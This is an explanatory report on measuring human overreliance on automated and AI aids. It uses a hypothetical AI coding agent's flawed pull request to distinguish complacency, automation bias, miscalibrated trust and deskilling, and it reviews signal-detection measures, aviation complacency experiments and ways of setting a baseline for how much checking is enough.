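# Measuring overreliance: how to tell complacency, automation bias, miscalibrated trust and deskilling apart

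## What overreliance is, and why one score cannot explain it

Overreliance means accepting an automated system's output when the person should have rejected it. Researchers first studied it in people who supervised machinery, such as pilots and plant operators. It now concerns anyone who has to check what an AI system writes, recommends or decides. The general word for such a system is an aid, which means any automated or AI system that watches, advises or produces work that a person has to check.

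In a hypothetical example, a software team lets an AI coding agent propose changes to its program. Each proposal is a pull request, a bundle of edits that a human reviewer must approve before it joins the main code. The agent proposes keeping users' permissions in memory so that pages load faster. The automated tests pass, the description is clear and confidently worded, and the reviewer approves the change. But the new code doesn't clear the stored permissions when an administrator withdraws someone's access, so a dismissed employee can keep opening files for up to a day.

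The reviewer may have approved the change without looking at the code, having skimmed the description and seen that the tests passed, because the agent's changes had been good for weeks. This is complacency, which means checking an aid less than a stated normative baseline calls for. The baseline is the amount of checking an ideal reviewer would do, given the error rate, the stakes, and the time and effort that checking takes. Or the reviewer may have noticed that the function for withdrawing access leaves the stored permissions unchanged, but trusted the agent's assurance that everything stays up to date over the code on the screen. This is automation bias, which means giving an aid's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, or using it in place of that evidence.

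A reviewer may also approve too much because they overestimate the agent. If they think it gets 99 changes in 100 right when it actually gets 90 right, they may check as carefully as that belief warrants and still let too many errors through. Their trust is miscalibrated, meaning that their belief about the aid's reliability does not match its actual reliability. Or the reviewer may have read every line with proper suspicion and missed a problem they would have caught two years earlier, when they still wrote this sort of code themselves. This is deskilling, a decline in what a person can do without an aid, caused by using it.

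| Cause | What has gone wrong | Time it takes to develop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Attention | A run of apparently reliable output, over hours or weeks | A log of what the reviewer opened, set against the normative baseline |
| Automation bias | Weighing of evidence | A single decision is enough | The reviewer saw the contrary evidence and approved anyway, but rejects the same code when it comes without the agent's assurance |
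| Miscalibrated trust | Belief | Weeks of experience, or no time at all if the belief comes from the aid's reputation | The reviewer's estimates that changes are correct, compared with how many were |
| Deskilling | Ability | Months or years | Falling scores on comparable changes without the aid, compared with earlier scores and with people who did not use it |

Different causes of overreliance need different remedies. Training does little for a reviewer who missed a fault because they never opened the file. Requiring reviewers to open every file addresses that problem, but it does not help someone who can no longer recognise the fault.

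### Reliance is what people do, trust is what they think

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review how researchers use the term "overreliance" for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They define it as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs or by delegating decisions inappropriately, and they stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. Their example, which is close to the case above, is a programmer who accepts generated code that contains security vulnerabilities. They use "overreliance" for single instances and "overdependence" for the long-run habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement, and either can lead to deskilling.

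This usage still includes some causes. The programmer in the example defers to the model despite having the information or expertise to act differently, and the review includes misaligned trust or expectations in what the various definitions share. The example is therefore a poor fit for a reviewer who approves broken code because they have lost the expertise to judge it, as is the shared definition for one who approves the same code in a hurry despite having accurate beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues also had language models sort 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and for that purpose they defined overreliance as relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. By that definition, a reviewer who approves ten sound changes without reading them has overrelied ten times, even though all ten approvals were correct. It is clearer to use "overreliance"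 for the outcome, accepting what one should have rejected, and to leave the cause open until there is evidence about it.

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on an aid's output, while trust is the attitude or belief that the aid will perform well. People can rely on an aid they distrust because they are short of time or have no alternative, and they can carefully check the output of one they trust.

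In surveys, code reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, covered eight kinds of change. For every kind, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written work without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed.

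Experiments give a less tidy picture. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision that carried either a human or an AI label. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners who reviewed Python files. Humans had written all of the code, but some segments carried a label that attributed them to an AI tool. Participants looked at a segment for longer when it had the label, by about 60% for one 25-line piece. The jumps their eyes made from one resting point to the next stayed the same length, though, and Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of close reading. Many participants had said in interviews that they read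 the AI-labelled code more thoroughly. One test manager claimed to trust AI code more than human code and to pay it little attention, and yet spent more time on the labelled segments. (The files contained deliberate faults, but the experimenters did not score who found them, so whether the extra looking helped is unknown.)

A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of behaviour. The record also needs careful reading, because a completed review in a log doesn't necessarily mean that a person assessed the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests on GitHub and found that most AI-generated ones received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

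The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, the rejection of good output. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. When a reviewer sends back a sound change, the team loses a working feature and perhaps spends an afternoon on needless rewriting. Underreliance matters for measurement because the easiest way to make fewer errors of one kind is to make more of the other.

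### Three things hidden in the accepted-error rate

The obvious measure of overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. A reviewer who sees 50 faulty changes and approves 20 has an accepted-error rate of 40%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, and 13 of the experiments reported an overreliance score of this general kind.

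Part of that 40% may have nothing to do with the aid. If the reviewer also misses 40% of comparable faults in colleagues' code, the rate for the agent's changes is no evidence that the agent influenced the reviewer. Raees and Papangelis describe the same problem with advice. Traditional scoring counts people as overreliant when they receive wrong advice and give the wrong answer, even if they would have answered wrongly alone and may simply have made the same mistake as the adviser. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, for example, the score rose because the task was harder. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex, and the researchers found no clear evidence that this depended on whether the revisions were labelled as human or AI.

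In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments deal with this by collecting the person's own answer before showing the advice. That works for a diagnosis or a forecast. It is awkward for code review, because the reviewer has no answer to give before the change exists, so a separate test has to measure the reviewer's unaided ability.

The amount of checking enters as well. Assume that a reviewer approves whatever they do not examine. Then

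accepted-error rate = 1 − (share of faulty changes examined × share of examined faults the reviewer objects to).

A reviewer who examines every change but objects to only 60% of the faults has an overreliance rate of 40%. A reviewer who examines only 60% of the changes and objects to every fault in them has the same rate, but the first reviewer needs to get better at recognizing faults, while the second needs to examine more of the changes.

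The accepted-error rate also depends on how readily a reviewer objects in general. A reviewer who rejects every change has an accepted-error rate of zero, but is useless because they reject the correct changes too. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design work tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they warn that scoring only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion", so they include true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and score both.

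### Signal detection: telling faults apart versus being ready to object

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell faulty work from sound work and how readily they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. For a code reviewer, the signal is a fault. Objecting to a faulty change is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Objecting to a sound change is a false alarm. The accepted-error rate is the miss rate, or one minus the hit rate, so it leaves out how the reviewer handled sound changes.

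In signal detection theory, each change gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty changes give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the amounts overlap because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks fine. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average evidence from faulty changes and the average from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

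Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by way of a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas, in the simplest version of the theory, where the evidence is equally spread for sound and faulty changes, are

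d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A d' of zero means the reviewer objects to sound and faulty changes equally often. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means they object on little evidence.

Suppose reviewer A objects to 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, A has a d' of 0.84 + 1.28, about 2.1, and a c of about 0.2. Reviewer B objects to 60% of faulty changes and only 2.5% of sound ones. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2.5%) is −1.96, B has a d' of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.85. Out of 100 faulty changes, A approves 20 and B approves 40, even though B can tell faulty code from sound at least as well as A. B therefore needs a reason to object on weaker evidence, rather than training in spotting faults.

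Whether B ought to speak up sooner depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues, who use the same two formulas, describe overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. They also give the standard rule for the best threshold for objecting, which rises as faults become rarer and falls as a missed fault becomes more harmful relative to a needless objection. If one change in ten is faulty, then by this rule A's threshold is right when a missed fault does between five and six times as much harm as a needless objection. B's is right only if a missed fault does about 1.4 times as much harm, which is hard to defend for code that controls access to private files.

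Real data show how flattering the accepted-error rate can be. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged such things as skin lesions, news headlines and hotel reviews with an AI's advice. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people kept their own answer 80% of the time, an accepted-error rate of only 20%. But when the AI was right and the person had been wrong, they took the advice only 34% of the time. Put through the formulas, those averages give a d' of about 0.4. People were mostly sticking to their first answer, with little ability to tell good advice from bad. (A reader who goes to the original should know that Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as the hit and accepting wrong advice as the false alarm. That leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive value there means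 a tendency to reject the AI's advice.)

Neither number identifies a cause by itself. A reviewer's c may be too high because they overestimate the agent's reliability or because they give way to its assurances case by case. Sensitivity (d') is also an unreliable measure of skill, because anything that stops a reviewer from noticing relevant cues can lower it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several such obstacles, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and deficits of attention, motivation and training.

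Suppose that reviewer A's skills stay intact, but A starts approving one change in four without reading it. A's hit rate drops from 80% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 7.5%. The accepted-error rate is now 40%, the same as B's, while d' has fallen from 2.1 to 1.7 and c has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. These figures make A seem both less able and more lenient than before. An evaluator could see from a log of the files A opened that A had stopped reading a quarter of the changes.

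## Complacency: checking less than the situation calls for

The word "complacency" came into automation research from reports of aviation incidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of things that went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where staff label the causes. Their coding manual from that year defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can make a person less vigilant because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes both definitions and adds that researchers thought the problem serious but agreed on little about what complacency was or how to measure it.

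Both definitions describe a state of mind, and neither mentions automation. People who work in safety still use the word that broadly. *ASOS Research Brief Complacency* (2023), from the aviation-safety company ARGUS, reviewed 50 reports of complacency among flight crews. The most common reason, in 18 of them, was that the crew knew the airport well. Aerossurance's *Complacency* reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch recorded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined. In one near miss from 2015, a team with no aid to check walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done so earlier that day without trouble.

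Automation researchers narrowed the word in different ways. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction", which makes complacency the miss itself. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define it as sub-optimal monitoring of automation, so a miss is only one possible result. Calling a reviewer complacent in the first sense doesn't explain why they accepted an error, because it only restates that they failed to notice it.

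Most later work cites the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They found three features common to the various definitions of complacency: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard requires, and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance. These features describe behaviour rather than self-satisfaction, but applying them requires deciding how much monitoring is enough.

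### The experiments of the 1990s

Most of the evidence comes from experiments based on one set-up. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered to keep a drifting marker on target, managed the fuel supply by switching pumps on and off, and watched engine gauges for abnormal readings, all at the same time. An automated routine detected and corrected most of the malfunctions shown on the gauges. When the routine failed to react, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

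The experimenters varied how often the automated routine worked. According to Prinzel, it caught 87.5% of the malfunctions throughout for one group and 56.25% throughout for another, and for the remaining participants it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four 30-minute sessions. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

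The two constant groups were about equally bad at catching failures, even though one group's automation let through nearly half the malfunctions and the other's let through one in eight. The automation's constant behaviour mattered, rather than how reliable it was. Prinzel suggests an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of something when they first meet it and don't reconsider that view as long as the thing keeps appearing in the same form. On that account, switching between reliability levels made people look again.

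The participants were able to see the failures. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, so that participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected nearly all the failures, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. This fits an earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in which people directed simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that failed once early and once late. Thackray and Touchstone expected complacency to show by the end, but participants responded slowly to the early failure and faster to the late one. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this result to the short session and the lack of other tasks.

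People with constant automation still overlooked its failures when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where the steering was, so the gauges' earlier off-centre position doesn't fully explain the misses. Realism was a more serious worry, since no airline would fly with a monitoring system that missed 44% of engine malfunctions, or even 12.5%. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore arranged for the automation to fail only once in a 30-minute session. With all three tasks to do, many participants missed that one failure, and more missed it when it came late than early.

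Professionals show the effect too. Singh, Molloy and colleagues found it in pilots in 1998. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency appears in both novices and experts, that simple practice doesn't remove it, and that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

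### From a missed failure to a complacent person

None of these experiments observed complacency directly. The performance measure was the number of failures that people detected, and the step from there to complacency is an argument:

1. People miss more faults when a steady aid is watching for them than when they watch alone or have an unsteady aid.
2. They miss more because they look less.
3. They look less than they ought to.
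4. Therefore they are complacent.

The experiments support the opening claim well. It is plausible that people miss faults because they look less, but this needs separate evidence, since a person can look straight at an odd reading and not take it in, or take it in and decide it isn't odd enough to act on. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a page in an aviation safety reference, uses signal detection terms to explain that a miss can come from a faint signal or a high criterion, neither of which depends on how often someone looks. Detection scores cannot separate these possibilities, but eye-tracking data can help.

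The weakest claim is that people look less than they ought to. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed it in 2000, pointing out that a person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them all the time. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures because they are looking elsewhere.

Suppose that an engine fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then disappears. Suppose also that steering and fuel matter so much that the best policy is to glance at the gauges once every 30 seconds. A person who follows that policy exactly will catch one fault in three. That is a detection rate of 33%, the same as in the constant-reliability groups, from somebody who has done nothing wrong. (The durations are invented. The experiment didn't establish what the best policy was, which was the complaint.)

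In a 2003 paper, Moray named three kinds of monitor according to how often they sample the aid's behaviour. A complacent monitor samples less often than the optimum, a sceptical monitor samples more often, and a "eutactic" monitor, a word Moray coined from the Greek for "well" and "arranged", samples at the optimum. The sceptic will usually catch more failures than the eutactic monitor, so a test that scored only detection would rank the sceptic higher. But the extra checks take time away from other tasks, such as steering and managing fuel in the flight simulation, or reviewing other people's changes and doing one's own programming in the case of code review.

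Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds, writing that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie with the design of the system.

Their argument shows that a miss doesn't prove complacency, but it doesn't show that the people in the 1993 experiment were monitoring well, and the results make that hard to believe. One would expect an aid that lets 44% of malfunctions through to deserve more attention than one that lets through 28% on average, as the changeable automation did. Yet the people with the worse aid detected far fewer of its failures. If they missed more because they looked less often, either they were looking too seldom or the people with the changeable automation were looking too much.

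Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, partly supplied the missing standard. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind, assigned a penalty to departures from it, and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties, which supports the complacency explanation. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people gain good experience with the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance. People may instead start out bad at dividing their attention among several tasks and slowly improve.

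### Hard cases for the definition

A definition of complacency based on a normative baseline should give sensible results in awkward cases. In the earlier example of a reviewer checking an AI coding agent's changes, suppose the team has worked out, as a baseline, that the reviewer should read every change that touches access control and a random one in five of the rest.

A reviewer who follows this rule will approve about four in five faulty low-risk changes without reading them. If one of them eventually breaks the billing page, the reviewer still wasn't complacent, even if the log looks bad to an investigator who already knows which change caused the failure. If the team finds the outcome unacceptable, it underestimated the stakes and should change the rule.

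A reviewer who reads none of the access-control changes for a month seems complacent, even if none of the changes was faulty. But by the three features in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, this person isn't complacent, because there has been no observable effect. If 2% of such changes are faulty and 20 arrive in a month, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so a reviewer who checks nothing would have a clean record in about two months out of three.

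For measurement, it is better to treat the effect as something complacency makes more likely than to require it for a diagnosis. If an effect is required, two reviewers with identical habits can get different diagnoses because one was lucky. The requirement does stop researchers from calling people complacent for skipping checks that never mattered, but a good baseline already prevents this because it doesn't call for those checks.

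The most awkward case is a person who has too much to check. If 60 access-control changes arrive each day and each takes 15 minutes to read properly, reading them all takes 15 hours. A reviewer who reads steadily for eight hours gets through 32 and approves the other 28 unread because the team's tool doesn't allow changes to stay pending. That is far less checking than the stakes demand, but as much as an ideal reviewer could have done in the same day.

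The word "complacency" applies only when a reviewer checks less than they could have, because the definition concerns how they use their attention, and this reviewer had none to spare. They still checked less than the stakes called for, but the cause was the workload, and more hours, fewer changes or a different approval tool would fix it. An overloaded reviewer can still be complacent. If they spend the eight hours on the shortest changes and skip the ones that handle administrators' passwords, they are checking less where the baseline calls for more, and a count of changes read would not show this.

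This case may resemble the laboratory experiments more than it appears to. The 1993 effect appeared when people had three tasks and vanished when they had one, so it occurs in conditions where the best policy is to leave a good deal unwatched. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to show that people did worse than they could have while handling all their tasks.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty raises a different problem, about what counts as a check. In June 1995 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading. Parasuraman and Manzey cite the grounding as an example of complacency. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, instead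 reconstruct it from the crew's perspective to understand how the automation shaped what the crew thought and did.

The officers still plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the receiver that was wrong. A count of plotted positions would have made the crew look diligent. A baseline therefore has to count only checks that could have exposed the fault, which on this ship meant comparing the satellite position with the separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge. Similarly, a code reviewer who carefully reads only the agent's own summary of each change is no better protected than one who reads nothing.

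### Is complacency only a folk label?

Some critics would stop using the word "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea about the mind that a science has adopted. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove such models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

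SKYbrary's list of terms that writers have equated with complacency supports the charge about labels. It includes overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). According to the page, looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency. Self-satisfaction may also be the wrong thing to look for. When Prinzel tested people on the flight simulation, confidence in their own ability to monitor seemed to reduce the potential for complacency, although it also limited how they managed their workload.

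Accident reports illustrate the critics' objection. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The flaps and slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, were not extended. The crew had not gone through the taxi checklist, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident in part to the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation. A checklist is a very clear baseline, so it is fair to say that the crew checked less than they should have. But the word "complacent" also implies that an unworried state of mind was the cause, and the evidence for that is the same skipped checklist.

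In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker argued that Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which connects complacency with biased attention and lost situation awareness, is circular. Dekker recalled that John Flach, another human-factors researcher, had warned of this circularity in such models. The investigator says a pilot lost track of events because of complacency, but infers the complacency from the fact that the pilot lost track of events.

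In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to criticism from Dekker and Hollnagel and from Dekker and Woods, whose 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* mainly criticised the practice of dividing work between people and machines by listing what each does better. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support each one, and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports and can distinguish it from performance, so claims about it can be shown to be false.

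This argument is a persuasive defence of human-factors research in general, but an incomplete defence of complacency as a concept, because complacency was the critics' main example and isn't among the three concepts. The success of those three doesn't establish that complacency is valid too. A researcher can ask people how much they trust an aid and then see whether they rely on it, and the two measurements might disagree. If the only sign of complacency is a missed failure, there is no second measurement to compare it with.

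Defining complacency as checking less than a baseline supplies the second measurement. A team can state how much checking it expects before it knows which changes are faulty, then log what the reviewer opens. If the reviewer checked as much as expected, the claim of complacency is false, whatever the reviewer missed. This is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's recommendation to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, at least when complacency means only under-checking and not a state of mind.

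Complacency explains less than people want it to. If a log falls below the baseline, we know that someone checked too little, but not why. In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the label and asking instead whether people failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and decided to tolerate it. Among code reviewers, this distinction would separate miscalibrated trust from a wish to finish work and go home, though both could produce identical logs.

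The critics' remaining argument is that nobody can show a person checked too little without knowing how often they should have checked. SKYbrary notes that the best sampling rate for a person supervising an automated system is difficult to define. This is a real problem for fine distinctions, such as whether a pilot should glance at an engine gauge every 20 seconds or every 30. It matters less in extreme cases. If a reviewer had time to spare but opened none of the month's access-control changes, we can conclude that they should have opened some, even without knowing the ideal number.

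## Measuring how much people check against how much they should

Researchers have tried to work out how much checking is enough by considering how fast an instrument changes, what evidence would confirm or refute a particular output, or how the effort of checking compares with its benefit. These approaches set different standards, and a person can meet one but fall short of another.

### How often to look at a dial

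In 1964 John Senders, who studied how people divide their visual attention, used a theorem from signal engineering to calculate how often someone should look at an instrument. If a needle swings back and forth once every ten seconds, a person who glances at it every ten seconds will find it at the same point each time and may think it isn't moving. To follow it, they need to look at least twice per swing. Most needles move less regularly, but an irregular movement is mathematically a mixture of regular swings at different speeds. If the fastest of these repeats W times per second, a frequency called the bandwidth, Senders's rule is to look at least 2W times per second.

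*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a threshold. The fastest needle had a bandwidth of 0.64 cycles per second, so the rule required at least 1.28 glances per second. The slowest, at 0.08, required one about every six seconds. The students' glance rate followed bandwidth (W) almost perfectly, at 0.05 + 2.44W glances per second, slightly more than the rule requires.

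In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials, and their glances fitted the rule less well. The glance rate still rose in a straight line with bandwidth, but the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, the students looked at the fastest dial about half as often as they should have, and at the slowest about three times as often as they should have. In Moray's terms, they were complacent about the fastest dial and sceptical about the slowest. Senders thought the students might have forgotten where the slow needles were and looked again to remind themselves.

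A glance at a dial may show how fast the needle is moving as well as where it is, and an observer who can use both needs only W looks per second instead of 2W. On that assumption, the students watched the fastest dial almost exactly as often as they needed to. So a researcher's assumption about how much a person takes in at a glance can halve the baseline and remove the grounds for calling someone complacent.

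When Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment, the averages closely resembled Senders's. But the students didn't look at regular intervals. Whether they looked at a dial depended on its needle's position and speed. This makes sense because a needle just short of its limit needs another look sooner than one far from it. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) sets out periodic, random and conditional models of watching, all of which researchers use to describe the link between bandwidth and glance rate. A count of glances therefore can't distinguish a person who looks at the right moments from one who looks equally often at the wrong ones.

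The rule also treats every dial as equally important and leaves out Moray and Inagaki's point that attention to one display takes attention away from the others. Jaime Carbonell's model addressed both problems. Because each look at one instrument delays a look at the rest, the best policy is to look next at the instrument with the greatest current risk. That risk is the harm from missing a crossed limit multiplied by the chance that the needle has crossed it. The chance grows with the time since the last look.

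A better-known model, SEEV, comes from Christopher Wickens and colleagues. It predicts where people will look from four things: salience (how much a display stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move to reach it), expectancy (how often something happens there) and value (how much it matters). It can also serve as a baseline for where people should look if one keeps expectancy and value, counts effort as the time it takes, and treats salience as a distraction. Effort clearly matters in practice, since the students in the replication came closer to Senders's rule when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at its outer edges.

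All this works best for a continuous signal with a known bandwidth, such as cabin pressure or engine temperature. Code review has no such signal, because a pull request either contains a fault or doesn't, and that won't change while the reviewer is looking at something else.

### What it takes to confirm a diagnosis

For an aid that gives advice, a more natural baseline is the evidence a person would need to confirm that advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this baseline in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, where they measured checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures.

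Their participants ran AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems normally keep conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically. When a valve blocks or a sensor fails, an aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator is supposed to confirm the diagnosis first, using tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes. Each of these readings is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it appears for ten seconds. The operator has two other jobs, which in one version are writing down a reading every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appears.

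Because operators have to open the hidden readings to see them, a computer can record which ones they check. For every possible diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings an operator would have to see to verify it. The operator's score was the proportion of those readings that they opened. A score of 1 means they verified the diagnosis completely, and 0 means they accepted the aid's diagnosis without opening any of the listed readings.

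Participants checked less information than they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to have checked least, though incomplete checking didn't always lead to the error. To reduce complacency, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also let some participants experience rare failures of the aid during training. These participants later verified its diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, though this didn't eliminate complacency.

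In a companion study published the same year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students deal with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, and students opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed during those faults. On the last fault the diagnosis was false, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, some of them after opening everything they needed. The students who caught the error had opened 89% of the needed readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it, so the difference in checking was visible in the log well before the false diagnosis.

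In this study the aid failed in a different way during training, giving no alarm for two of the ten faults but always diagnosing correctly when it did give one. Students who had experienced these failures made about 19 clicks per minute while the aid indicated no fault, compared with 14 for students who had only been told that failures might occur. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the students who had experienced failures overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. But the two groups were equally lax about verifying diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, false diagnoses during training made people verify diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor the system more between alarms.

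So a person doesn't have a single level of complacency towards an aid. A code reviewer who has caught the agent giving a false explanation may read its explanations carefully from then on, but still never ask which files the agent should have changed and didn't. Of the two measures, only the verification score has a built-in baseline. A rate of 19 clicks per minute is higher than 14, but nobody has established whether either is enough.

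The main weakness of the evidence rule is that it always requires complete verification, no matter how rarely the aid fails or how little a failure would matter. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, used a newer version of AutoCAMS. Participants who had met no failure opened 92.0% of the needed readings, and those who had met one early on opened 97.4%. The rule classes both groups as complacent, although it is hard to see much wrong with opening 92% of the readings while doing two other tasks.

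A percentage also treats every piece of evidence as equally useful. To verify the permissions change from the start of this report, a reviewer might need to see four things: the code that stores permissions, the code that reads them back, the function that withdraws access, and a test in which an administrator withdraws it. Someone who opens everything except the withdrawal function scores 75%, but learns nothing about the fault if the test covers only new users. Someone who opens only that function scores 25% and could find the fault. Someone also has to list the necessary evidence, which is feasible for a simulation with a few possible faults but may take longer than the review itself for a large change to an unfamiliar program.

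### When a check is worth its cost

The third kind of baseline brings in the error rate and the stakes. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance that the check catches an error × loss from a missed error > cost of the check.

Suppose that reading a change properly takes 15 minutes (0.25 hours) and catches 80% of faults, and that a missed fault takes the team 40 hours to repair. If 2% of the agent's changes are faulty, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.64 hours, or about 38 minutes. That is more than the 15 minutes the check takes, so the reviewer should check. If 0.5% are faulty, a check saves 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes, and isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is 0.25 / (0.8 × 40), or about 0.8%.

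A reviewer who approves a change without opening it is complacent if the error rate is 2% but rational if it is 0.5%, even though the logs are identical in both cases.

Reviewers can usually choose something between a full check and no check. Suppose a three-minute skim catches 40% of faults. In a team with an error rate of 0.5%, the skim saves nearly five minutes per change on average, so the ideal reviewer skims each change and stops there. In a team with an error rate of 2%, the remaining 12 minutes of a full reading save about 19 more, so a reviewer who only skims is checking too little.

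An average error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of change. If one change in ten touches access control and 4% of those are faulty, while only about 0.1% of the others are, the overall rate is still only about 0.5%. A reviewer who looked only at the average would skip every check, which would be right for most changes but badly wrong for those that touch access control.

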